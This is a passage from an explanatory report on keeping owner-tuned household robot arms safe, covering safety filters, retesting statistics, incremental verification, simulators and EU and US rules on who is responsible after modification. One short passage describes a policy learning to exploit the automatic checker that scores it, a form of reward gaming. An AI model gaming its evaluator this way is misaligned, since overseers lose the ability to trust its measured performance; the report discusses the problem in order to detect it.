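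Even a fully separate filter affects how the policy behaves. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle could push the arm into positions that were rare in its training data, such as unusually high ones, where it behaved erratically and failed to recover. On the longest tasks, completion fell from 54.3% without the filter to 46.3% with it. Two tuned versions of a policy may behave differently after the same intervention, so testing the filter with one does not show that it will work with the other. The researchers in these experiments added filters to unchanged policies. They did not test whether one filter keeps working as an owner repeatedly changes the policy, which is the most important question for customisation.

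### Hazards that the limits miss

A barrier function for distance prevents collisions with whatever it is set to avoid. Many injuries in a home would have other causes, and ISO 10218 leaves out some of these hazards. Its second part does not cover processing materials such as food and pharmaceuticals, or handling inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid.

A **scalding drink** can burn somebody even if the arm moves slowly, keeps its distance and never touches them. The manufacturer could add a temperature sensor, a rule against serving anything too hot and a limit on the cup's tilt, but an emergency stop may still cause a spill. When the arm slows by 1 metre per second every second, the tea in a mug 8 centimetres wide rises about 0.4 centimetres at the front. It can rise up to twice that if the braking starts suddenly, which could spill tea from a mug filled to within half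 a centimetre of the rim. Braking harder protects the face but makes a spill more likely, so the layer needs a rule for balancing the two risks, and perhaps a limit on how full the mug may be.

The safety layer limits contact force, but the limit may be too high for a **fragile user**. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work with people, sets its contact limits at the onset of pain. The limits differ for knocks and pinches and depend on the shape of the surface. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain began below those limits. Someone with thin skin or brittle bones might be injured by a force that causes most adults only slight pain, even if the layer works as designed.

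Delivering the **wrong medicine** is harder to prevent with a fixed constraint. Suppose the owner always prefers the quicker of two deliveries, and the vitamins are nearer than the heart tablets. A policy tuned on these preferences could learn to fetch the vitamins instead, without breaking any physical limit. The manufacturer could require the arm to scan a barcode and compare it with a list of prescriptions. This would catch the wrong box, but not a second dose of the right medicine unless the system also recorded when the person last took it.

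Filters also can't help much when the danger comes from the robot doing nothing. If fine-tuning makes a robot arm ignore a request for an inhaler, the filter has no unsafe movement to block.

The manufacturer can still bring more behaviours under the layer's control. For example, a sensor in the gripper could prevent the arm from releasing a cup until somebody pulls on it, and a separate cough detector that tuning cannot change could make the arm pause. Each rule reduces retesting of the policy but adds a component that engineers must initially verify. The manufacturer still has to test each tuned version for any behaviour without a rule.

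### When users want to tune the safety layer

A fixed layer applies the same limits to everyone, but people differ in what makes them feel safe. Prabhakar and Billard, whose proposal for personal safety limits is discussed in the first section, suggest that users watch demonstrations and label them safe, risky or unsafe. Software would learn a safety filter from these labels. Users could relabel the same demonstrations as their views change, and the software could save them time by requesting labels mainly for movements near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

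How the robot combines this personal filter with the fixed layer is crucial. If the robot may act only when both filters allow it, then:

permitted actions = actions the fixed layer allows ∩ actions the personal filter allows

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to both sets. Under this rule, a user who relabels a fast hand-over from "risky" to "safe" can remove a restriction they added earlier, but can't go beyond the manufacturer's limits. If the personal filter replaced the fixed one, a few new labels could make the arm more dangerous than the approved version.

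Santos and colleagues' system lets users add restrictions by speaking to the robot. When someone says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model finds the area in the camera image and the system adds it to the forbidden areas. The system only adds areas, so a command cannot loosen the limits. In two simulated homes and a test on a real wheeled robot, only the version with both language feedback and a safety filter avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas people had described. On the real robot, that version took 26.2 seconds to complete the journey, compared with 17.6 for a planner that drove through the taped-off area.

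The wording of a command greatly affected the size of the forbidden area. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the size of the real one, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times as large. The system also needed about 3 seconds to update its limits. When a command came too late, the robot could not completely avoid the new area, so a spoken restriction is not a substitute for an emergency stop.

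Tightening a limit can also create new hazards. Suppose the arm is 0.35 metres from its owner's face when the owner tells it to stay half a metre away. Under the new limit, h is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, so the arm's current position counts as unsafe. With a at 1, the barrier rule now requires the arm to retreat at 0.15 metres per second or more, even if it is holding a full mug and someone is standing behind it. Before applying a new limit, the software should check that the arm can comply safely, and finish or cancel the hand-over first if necessary.

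| Change to the safety layer | Direction | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| The owner adds a forbidden area | Tightens | The arm is outside the area and can still move and stop safely |
| The owner lowers the top speed | Tightens | The new speed does not cause another problem, such as a rocking mug |
| The owner removes a restriction they added | Loosens, within the approved limits | The fixed limits still apply, and the original tests covered the restored range |
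| Someone raises the approved speed or force limit | Loosens | The safety case and approval, as for a new design |
| Someone raises the constant a | Loosens | Reaction time and braking |
| Someone replaces or retrains the face detector | Unclear | All distance limits that rely on it |

A change may loosen the limits in ways that a list of them doesn't show. Raising the value of a leaves the minimum distance at 0.30 metres, but the arm reaches it faster and may overshoot. A new face detector changes no limit, but if it places the face 5 centimetres too far away, the arm will come 5 centimetres too close. When it is unclear whether a change loosens or tightens the limits, the manufacturer should treat it as loosening them until tests show otherwise.

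The owner's sense of safety is weak evidence for relaxing a limit. In the interviews for *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), one participant felt safer with a robot that adapted to people because its programmer had evidently considered their safety. That is a reasonable ground for trust, but it doesn't help determine how much distance the robot needs to stop.

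## How can a tuned system be retested without repeating everything?

A fixed safety layer can't cover every hazard, so a manufacturer still has to test how each tuned version behaves. Repeating the original tests is expensive because it takes many trials to show that serious failures are rare. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reuse the evidence behind the original approval. Methods that suit large robot policies can find new failures but can't prove there are none, and those that produce proofs have so far worked only on much smaller models.

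### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a drink-serving arm fails in a share p of its hand-overs, and each hand-over is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n hand-overs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the manufacturer needs enough trials that an arm failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p when p is small

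(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20.) For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives the roughly 3,000 trials mentioned earlier, which take 50 hours at a minute each. If 10,000 owners each have their own version, the total is 30 million hand-overs, or 57 years of continuous testing on a single arm. The next round of tuning would require another 30 million. Allowing one failure per version would make the test easier to pass but would raise the number of trials from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

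A manufacturer could instead test whether tuning has made the arm worse. Say the approved version fails in 1% of hand-overs and the tuned one in 2%. If each version makes n attempts, the difference between their observed failure rates has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of:

√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n)

For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the true difference of 0.01 must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

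n = 2.80² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 trials of each version

A test of this size would still give many wrong results across a large number of owners. If tuning did no harm to any of the 10,000 versions, about 250 would look worse than the approved version by chance, and another 250 would look better. Of the versions whose failure rate had doubled, one in five would pass.

### Running both versions on the same scenes

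The manufacturer can learn more from each trial by testing both versions in the same simulated scene, with the same cup, lighting and movements by the person. Then only scenes where one version fails and the other succeeds count as evidence that tuning changed the failure rate.

If tuning made no difference overall, each of those scenes would be equally likely to go either way, and six scenes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. Suppose the tuned version repeats all the old failures and adds new ones in 1% of scenes. A set of 800 scenes then has about an 80% chance of containing at least six new failures, so the manufacturer needs about a third as many trials as before. The saving is smaller if tuning also corrects some old failures. The manufacturer can also store the approved version's results and reuse them for every owner.

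Random scenes are still an inefficient way to find rare failures. To choose better ones, the manufacturer could feed stored camera recordings to both versions, compare the movements they command, and start full simulations with the scenes where the commands differ most. This comparison should only set the order of testing, because a large difference may be harmless and a small one may bring the arm too close.

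*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a more systematic search. Two simulators run in parallel, one with the new version of a system and one with the old, while a learning program chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise. The program is rewarded for making the new version fail where the old one succeeds. It is also penalized for unlikely disturbances, which steers it toward the most plausible route to a failure. The penalty for each disturbance is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each add 4.6 points in total, while a single one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. The basic form of the method, which tests one system at a time, does not require access to a system's internal workings. It has worked on a collision avoidance system that the researchers had only as a compiled program.

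A search also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour, which is difficult when many movements would be acceptable. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking how behaviour changes between two related scenes. For the drink-serving arm, an engineer might check that adding a vase at the far end of the table does not bring the cup closer to the person's face. The engineer can do this without knowing the ideal path for the cup.

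CoCoMagic develops a collection of driving scenes alongside a collection of alterations to them, such as an extra pedestrian or different weather. It keeps the combinations in which one version of the driving system breaks an expected relationship much more severely than the other. To avoid situations that would never occur, the search starts from scenes recorded in operation and penalises large departures from them. Another algorithm then looks for simple rules that describe when the versions differ. For the arm, such a rule might be "the mug is heavy and the person is leaning forward". In simulated tests on Interfuser, a complete driving system, CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe differences between versions than simpler searches did.

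Comparing the tuned system with the original can't reveal a fault that both share, so it relies on the original approval being sound. Because a search deliberately picks difficult scenes, the share that end in failure is not the failure rate in normal use. A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but it doesn't give the 95% confidence that 3,000 random trials without a failure would.

### Checking recorded runs against written rules

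*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a regulator to check a robot's behaviour without seeing its software. The regulator writes safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements may change over time. One rule in the paper is that a robot that comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle must move away within 50 time steps. A separate program then calculates a margin for each rule in each recorded run, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a rule that the arm must stay at least 0.30 metres from the face, the margin is the closest distance in the run minus 0.30. If the closest distance is 0.34 metres, the margin is 0.04, and if it is 0.28 metres, the margin is −0.02.

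The rules and the software that checks them can stay the same for every tuned version, but each version needs new recordings. Measuring margins can also reveal a decline before the arm fails, and it takes far fewer trials than counting failures. Suppose the margin averages 0.06 metres and typically varies by 0.02. Detecting a fall in the average to 0.05 would take about 63 runs of each version, with the same error rates as before. The average can hide a rare, severe failure, so this check can give an early warning but can't replace the larger test.

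Sakano and colleagues recorded 100 runs each of two policies, one that plays a racing game and one that steers a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. They then changed the rewards to discourage the violations, retrained the policies and recorded another 100 runs of each.

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
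| Game: don't accelerate during a sharp turn | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average rise is 39.5 percentage points. The paper gives 43.8, apparently by counting the rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points. Some of the robot's improvement may come from the extra training alone, since the researchers deliberately started with an under-trained policy and did not compare the result with a policy given the same extra training without feedback from the rules.

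The margins measure how severe a violation is, which the percentages do not. In the game, the share of runs that obeyed the track rule rose from 8% to 99% after retraining, but the one remaining violation was as severe as the worst one before. Even 100 runs without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below about 3%. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not search for rare events.

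### Reusing a mathematical proof

A proof can cover every input within a defined range, while tests cover only the situations somebody tries. Many methods for proving properties of neural networks apply to those built from ReLU neurons, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once a verifier (a program that searches for a proof) has determined which neurons are passing their input on, the network reduces to simple arithmetic.

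The verifier usually can't determine whether each neuron will be "on" or "off", so it calculates cautious limits on the network's possible outputs. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it picks a neuron, considers the two cases separately and repeats the process. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits, though a good verifier settles most of them in large groups.

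Incremental verification saves the list of splits from the original proof and uses it as a starting point for verifying the changed network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that the two networks must have the same architecture and similar weights. A model with a merged LoRA adapter has the same architecture as the original, and its weights may be similar if tuning was light.

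Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that works in three steps:

1. It verifies the original network and records each split as a branch of a tree.
2. It removes the splits that did little to settle the question.
3. It checks the changed network on the remaining branches, and makes new splits only where the old ones aren't enough.

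IVAN reuses the structure of the earlier proof but rechecks every conclusion, so the new proof is as strong as one made from scratch. In a small worked example, IVAN needed three calculations, while a verifier that started over needed nine.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Most of these tests used networks whose weights the researchers had rounded to save memory, which changes them only slightly. When the researchers altered every weight at random by up to 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With changes of up to 10%, it was slower than starting again for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% alteration changes a network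 more than practical fine-tuning does, but they didn't test any fine-tuned networks.

Other ways of reusing proofs help less with tuning. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves combinations of "on" and "off" neurons that the verifier has proved impossible. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but the saved combinations are valid only for further questions about the same network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies proofs that cover a range of values partway through a network, so that the verifier can stop early when the values for a new question fall inside that range. The benefit varied widely between networks, and in some cases checking the saved ranges took more time than it saved. The paper's improved method was on average only 1.13 times as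 fast as the existing one.

A manufacturer could also try to prove that the tuned network behaves like the original. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) do this in *Revisiting Differential Verification* for networks that engineers have made smaller and retrained before deployment. Owners tune an arm to change how it behaves, so full equivalence is the wrong goal. Proving equivalence for one part of its behaviour, such as its response to a cough, would be more useful, but engineers would first have to define that part mathematically.

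### Keeping a guarantee outside the changed region

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) starts from a different kind of proof, called a certificate, which gives every position of a robot a number. The number is at most 1 where the robot starts and much higher in unsafe places, and it must fall, on average, with each move until the robot reaches its target. This makes the robot unlikely to reach a place where the number is high. If the number is at least 10 in every unsafe place, the robot has at most a 1 in 10 chance of entering one, and so at least a 90% chance of reaching its target safely.

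Now suppose that something changes in one region, such as a spill on the floor of one room in a warehouse. Outside the region, the certificate is still correct. Inside it, the researchers assume the worst. If m is the lowest number anywhere in the region, the robot has at most a 1/m chance of ever entering it, so:

new guarantee = the smaller of the old guarantee and 1 − 1/m

In the paper's example, the robot had a guaranteed 88% chance of moving safely from one room to the next. After a change in a nearby room where m was about 3.3, the guarantee fell to 70%. Across 63 combinations of a task and a changed room, recycling a guarantee this way took about a thousandth of the computation needed to make a new certificate, which took about 15 minutes on average. The recycled guarantees averaged about 59% and the new certificates 51%, both far too low for a robot arm that works near somebody's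 face.

Lutz and colleagues changed the robot's surroundings but not its policy. Their argument would also hold if the policy changed only within a known region, because the robot would behave as before everywhere else. But owners tune the movements a robot makes every day. The starting position has a number of at most 1, so if tuning affects the arm there, m is at most 1 and no useful guarantee remains. VeRecycle is therefore best suited to changes in places the robot seldom visits.

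A manufacturer could instead limit when the tuning applies. The arm's software could use the owner's adapter only when the arm is more than 0.60 metres from anyone, and switch to the approved weights at closer range. The original tests of the final approach would then remain valid, as long as they covered every speed, angle and cup position the tuned arm might have when it reaches that distance. As with a safety layer, the distance measurement must not depend on the tuned weights.

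### Repairing a version that fails

When a tuned version fails a check, the simplest response is to discard it. The manufacturer can also use the failure to correct it. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, do this for policies in the form of decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about measured values. The process is a loop:

1. A verifier works out, step by step, every state that the policy could reach from any permitted start.
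2. If some of those states are unsafe, it traces them back to earlier states.
3. The policy trains again, with half of its practice runs starting from those earlier states and half from ordinary ones.
4. The verifier checks the new version.

The researchers tested the loop on two standard control problems. In one, a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. VESPA produced a policy that provably succeeded from every start in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 without the traced-back states. In the other, a cart must keep a pole balanced. The average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 without the traced-back states. No policy reached the target of 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. In ordinary trials, the repaired policies balanced the pole for less time on average than the originals.

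The pole experiment also shows why good test results can mislead. Six policies scored close to the maximum in ordinary trials, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts. At that failure rate, p, the 3/p rule means a tester would need about 25 million random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the policy fail at least once.

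In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) repaired neural networks for a prosthetic lower leg. Engineers write the safety requirements as mathematical constraints, which might include a limit on how fast the ankle turns. An optimisation program then searches for weights that satisfy the constraints while keeping the network as close as possible to its original training goal. This suits personal devices because the repair is meant to preserve what the network has learned about the user. In a shorter account, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, they verify only that the repaired network is safe locally, not in every situation.

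As with the chatbots, repair doesn't restore the approved baseline, so the manufacturer has to test the repaired version too.

### Which methods can handle a large policy?

IVAN verified collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each. Among the vision-language-action models in the ManiGuard study, SmolVLA has about 450 million weights and π0 has more than 3 billion.

| Method | What the researchers tested it on | Suitable for a large policy? |
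|---|---|---|
| Comparison search (Yousefizadeh and colleagues) | A complete driving system in simulation | Yes, in principle. It only has to run both versions, but each run takes time. |
| Rule checks on recordings (Sakano and colleagues) | Policies for a racing game and a small wheeled robot | Yes, in principle. It needs only recordings and accurate measurements. |
| Incremental verification (Ugare and colleagues) | Networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons | Not at present |
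| Certificate reuse (Lutz and colleagues) | A simulated robot described by two coordinates | Not at present |
| Verified repair (König and colleagues) | Decision trees for two simple control problems | No. It works only on decision trees. |
| Repair by optimisation (Majd and colleagues) | Controllers for a prosthetic lower leg | Not shown |

Faster computers alone won't close this gap. Large policies contain operations that are harder to analyse than ReLU neurons, and they take in camera images. To prove that an arm pauses for every cough, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that shows somebody coughing, which nobody has. The collision-avoidance networks are easier to verify partly because they work with a few physical quantities.

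A manufacturer could limit retesting by keeping the part of the robot that owners tune small. The owner's choices could train a small network that sets the arm's speed from its distance to the person and the weight of the cup. A verifier might then check each owner's network against a stopping rule. This would allow less personalisation than tuning the whole policy. The large policy would keep its approved weights, but its behaviour at the new speeds would still need testing.

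### Automatic checkers and simulators

People can't watch millions of trials, so software has to judge most of them. Wan and colleagues' survey of ways to check robot behaviour finds that the less time and resources a checker needs, the less its verdict reveals about whether the robot did the task properly. People give the most direct judgements, but they are slow and expensive. Signals from inside the policy take almost no resources to collect, but they measure how familiar a situation looks to the policy, and a policy can fail in a familiar-looking situation. The survey also reports that, across the benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

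Tuning can also make a checker less reliable. Developers often set a checker's alarm threshold using runs with known outcomes, so that it wrongly flags, for example, no more than 5% of successful runs. That figure holds only if later runs resemble those runs. A tuned arm moves differently, so someone may have to judge whether new runs succeeded and adjust the threshold after each round of tuning.

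The problem is worse if the same checker also guides the training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the checker scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. Wan and colleagues suggest also scoring the policy with a separate group of checkers before and after training. If the training checker's score rises by 0.20 but the group's score rises by 0.05, the separate group supports only a quarter of the gain. Robotics researchers do not yet have a shared test of how easily a policy can exploit a checker this way.

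Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but the evidence that it predicts real failures is weak. In ManiGuard, simulation predicted each policy's rate of safe task completion much better than it predicted violations. Sakano and colleagues' wheeled robot also turned more often on a real floor than in simulation, although the retrained version still took a smoother path than the original.

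One way to correct a simulator's results is to run some of the same scenes on a real robot. Wan and colleagues' method, SureSim, measures the average difference between paired real and simulated trials and shifts the simulated result by that amount. Suppose a simulated arm fails in 2 of 50 scenes, and a real arm fails in the same 2 and 3 others. The correction is 6 percentage points, so a failure rate of 3% over thousands of simulated trials becomes an estimate of 9%. With only 50 pairs, the correction is uncertain by about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a badly misleading simulator, but not to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

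SureSim's developers tested it on a single unchanging policy. Wan and colleagues note that the correction would need recalculating after retraining, because a retrained policy can put the robot in different situations. Each owner's version might therefore need its own real trials. A manufacturer can more safely rely on simulation to find failures, because engineers can repeat each suspicious scene on a real arm with cold water and nobody in reach.

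### Testing many personal versions together

There seems to be no published method for testing personalised robot policies as a group to save effort, even when 10,000 robot arms share the same base model and differ only in their adapters. Simple sampling doesn't work well.

Suppose the manufacturer runs 3,000 trials, each with a version picked at random from the 10,000. If none fails, it can be 95% confident that the average failure rate across all owners is below 1 in 1,000. But ten arms that failed every time would add only 1 in 1,000 to that average, so the fleet could pass the test even if ten people had arms that were certain to hurt them. The average helps estimate total injuries, but it doesn't show whether a particular owner's arm is safe.

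The manufacturer could reduce the number of versions instead. It could group owners with similar preferences, train 20 adapters to suit the groups, and test each one 3,000 times. That would take 60,000 trials, compared with 30 million for separate versions, and the results would stay valid until the manufacturer changed an adapter or people began using the arm differently. Each owner would get the adapter closest to their preferences, but an owner with unusual needs might find none of the 20 suitable.

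## Who is responsible once the user has changed the system?

Somebody has to run these tests and take responsibility if the tests miss a fault. Most safety rules give both jobs to whoever makes a significant change, on the assumption that this person knows they are changing the product. The owner of a drink-serving arm often doesn't realize this, because they only pick the quicker of two hand-overs.

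Responsibility can mean a duty to assess the changed product before anyone uses it, or a duty to pay compensation after it injures somebody. EU law deals with the two separately, so the fact that an owner has no duty to assess a change does not determine who must pay if the changed product injures somebody.

### Aircraft: the designer of the change

An aircraft manufacturer holds the type certificate for its design. Another company that designs a major change, such as a cargo door for a passenger jet, can apply for a supplemental type certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of supplemental type certificates* (2014), the supplemental certificate consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the aircraft's existing type certificate. The second company is responsible for the door it designed, while the manufacturer remains responsible for the original design.

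The second company's duties continue after approval. According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, they include reporting failures and defects, giving owners maintenance instructions, and redesigning the change if the FAA issues an airworthiness directive (a binding order to correct an unsafe condition). A rule reproduced by CustomsMobile also requires the company to give written permission to anyone it allows to use the certificate to alter an aircraft. This helps the company find the affected aircraft if the design is faulty.

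The owner of a robot arm who only gives feedback is not the designer of the tuned version, just as a pilot who tells the company that a door handle is stiff is not responsible for the redesigned handle. The company whose software turns that feedback into weights is much closer to being the designer. However, the holder of a supplemental certificate can correct one design for every aircraft that uses it, while a robot manufacturer with 10,000 owners would have to check that its correction worked with 10,000 different adapters.

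One of the aviation reporting rules would transfer badly to robotics. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) exempts certificate holders from reporting failures that they determine were due to "improper maintenance or use". Aviation has manuals and trained mechanics, so proper use can usually be defined. If robotics adopted the same exemption, a manufacturer could decide that an owner had chosen the wrong hand-overs and leave the resulting accidents out of its reports. The exemption would have to exclude accidents that result from feedback the owner gave through the manufacturer's own software.

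### Medical devices: inside and outside the maker's protocol

Hospitals sometimes retrain medical software themselves. *Artificial Intelligence*, a RAPS textbook chapter by Koen Cobbaert for specialists in medical regulation, sorts changes to a learning device by who controls them. In the simplest case, the maker updates the model and remains responsible for what it releases.

In Cobbaert's third scenario, a hospital trains its own copy of the model, following the maker's protocol and staying within the maker's limits and the device's intended use. Suppose a program predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital starts recording two more blood markers. If the maker has already shown that the model can use both markers and has described in the protocol how to add them, the hospital can train the model on its own patients' results, and the maker remains responsible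 for the device.

The fourth scenario covers a user who deliberately goes beyond the maker's limits, ignores the protocol or builds the model into a new device. In Cobbaert's example, a program reads the results of a common genetic test on samples from plants, animals or people, and another company trains it further until it is especially good at reading tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. That company takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities, even though the program has improved. A claim to detect one virus is more specific than the original claim, and the program needs to perform better to justify it. An EU hospital that made the same change for its own use would also take on these responsibilities.

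When an owner only gives feedback, the case is closest to the third scenario, except that the maker's software follows the protocol on the owner's behalf. If tuning takes the drink-serving arm past its approved speed, the arm is outside the maker's limits, as in the fourth scenario, but the owner did not intend that and broke no instructions. It would make more sense to treat this as a failure of the maker's protocol than as misuse by the owner.

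Cobbaert also separates control over learning from control over the device in use. A hospital that decides which trained version to install has control over learning, while a nurse with an emergency stop button has control over the device in use. The owner of the drink-serving arm can stop a hand-over that looks dangerous, but that doesn't let them decide whether a new version is safe enough to install.

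In the US, the FDA calls a person a remanufacturer if they significantly change a finished medical device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. Remanufacturers take on many of a manufacturer's duties. In 2024 guidance, the FDA distinguished this from servicing, which keeps a device within its original specifications or returns it to them. The distinction depends on what a company does to the device, whatever it calls itself. The FDA considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing, but not reinstalling the original maker's software to restore a device.

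If the arm were a medical device, a repair company that raised the arm's speed near the owner from 0.25 to 0.40 metres per second would probably be a remanufacturer. If the company instead restored the approved weights, it would be servicing the arm. An owner who answers the arm's questions is more naturally described as using the arm than as remanufacturing it, but the FDA wrote its definition for people who work on finished devices, and the definition does not address feedback from users.

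### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, but too much can make them unconscious or kill them. Some have gone much further than giving feedback. Around 2014, they began to connect their glucose sensors to their insulin pumps with software that patients and their families had written. The best-known systems are OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop. Every few minutes, the software reads the sensor, predicts the person's glucose level and adjusts the pump's insulin delivery.

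The early systems used older pumps that accepted radio commands from other devices. The pump and sensor worked as before, but users had replaced the part that decided the dose. The developers of these systems published free code and instructions instead of selling a finished device, so each user assembled a system and accepted its risks. In 2019 Medtronic recalled some of these pumps because an attacker could have used the same radio link to change a patient's dose.

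The results have been good. In a randomised trial by Burnside and colleagues, published in 2022, 97 children and adults used either an open-source system or a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Over 24 weeks, the open-source group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61.2% to 71.2%, while the other group's fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

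A larger study followed 558 people who had chosen to use Loop. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and they reported far fewer severe episodes of low glucose than in the three months before they started. This study had no comparison group, and people who build their own medical device are probably more attentive than most. The randomised trial had a comparison group but only partly addresses the concern about attentiveness, because its participants had training and support that a person working alone at home might lack.

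The FDA warned patients and doctors against unauthorised diabetes devices in May 2019, after a patient using one received too much insulin and needed medical treatment. Many specialists viewed the devices more favourably, and in 2022 an international group of medical and legal experts published guidance that supported doctors in helping patients who chose open-source systems.

Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, developed a version of Loop under the quality controls that medical device makers must follow, and supported its application with data from the study of Loop users. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. The software now had a manufacturer that the FDA could inspect and that had to report failures. The clearance did not cover changes users might later make to the open-source code.

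These systems show that users can change a dangerous device responsibly, and that evidence from their experience can support an approval. But their users knew they had replaced the dosing software, and could tell from their sensors within hours whether it was working. The owner of a drink-serving arm has no sensor reading of how close it is to causing an injury, and visitors to the owner's home have not accepted any risk.

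### Who must reassess the product in the EU?

Under the AI Act, a company can take over the original provider's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer (an organisation or person that uses the system) or "other third-party" becomes the provider:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system
- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
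- it gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer responsible under the Act for that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since July 2026, this has explicitly included adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A care home that retrained a medical arm could use this information to decide which tests to repeat. The original provider can avoid these duties if it clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception makes sense for a general chatbot, but it is hard to apply to an arm that was high-risk from the start.

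The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 13* excludes personal, non-professional use from the meaning of "deployer". Article 2(10), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts people who use AI this way from deployers' obligations. Neither passage exempts them from becoming a provider, so "other third-party", read literally, could include a private owner who substantially modified a medical arm at home.

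Lawmakers probably did not want such an owner to set up a quality management system. An owner who only gave feedback also has a simpler defence, which is that the provider's software made the modification. If the provider had planned and assessed that learning in advance, the change would not be a substantial modification.

The rule for machinery is clearer. Article 18 of the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a machine. That person must carry out the conformity assessment and declare on their "sole responsibility" that the machine complies. The article exempts non-professional users who modify their own machinery for their own use.

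This exemption clearly protects someone who buys an arm and tunes it for themselves. Its wording fits other common arrangements less well, such as a daughter tuning an arm that only her father uses, or a health insurer lending a patient an arm it owns. A court might interpret the exemption broadly enough to cover both, but a manufacturer could not be certain. A care home would not qualify because it uses the arm professionally.

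Importers and distributors face a stricter rule than other modifiers. Under Article 17, they take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance, even if the modification isn't substantial. A shop that tunes robot arms for its customers before delivery could easily meet that condition.

The exemption for private owners may also leave nobody responsible for assessing a machine after its owner changes it. A person who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer and must ensure it complies, but a person who substantially modifies one for their own use has no such duty. The regulation partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to anticipate changes. According to its preamble, their original risk assessment should cover foreseen software developments and risks from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour. The manufacturer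 of a robot arm that learns hand-overs from its owner should therefore assess that learning before selling the arm.

### Who pays for an injury?

Compensation falls under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It covers products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires.

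Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if they controlled the software or substantial modification that caused the defect. A manufacturer has control if it makes, authorises or consents to the change, or if it can supply software updates. The maker of the drink-serving arm would find it very difficult to argue that tuning was outside its control, since it wrote the training software and prompted the owner to use it.

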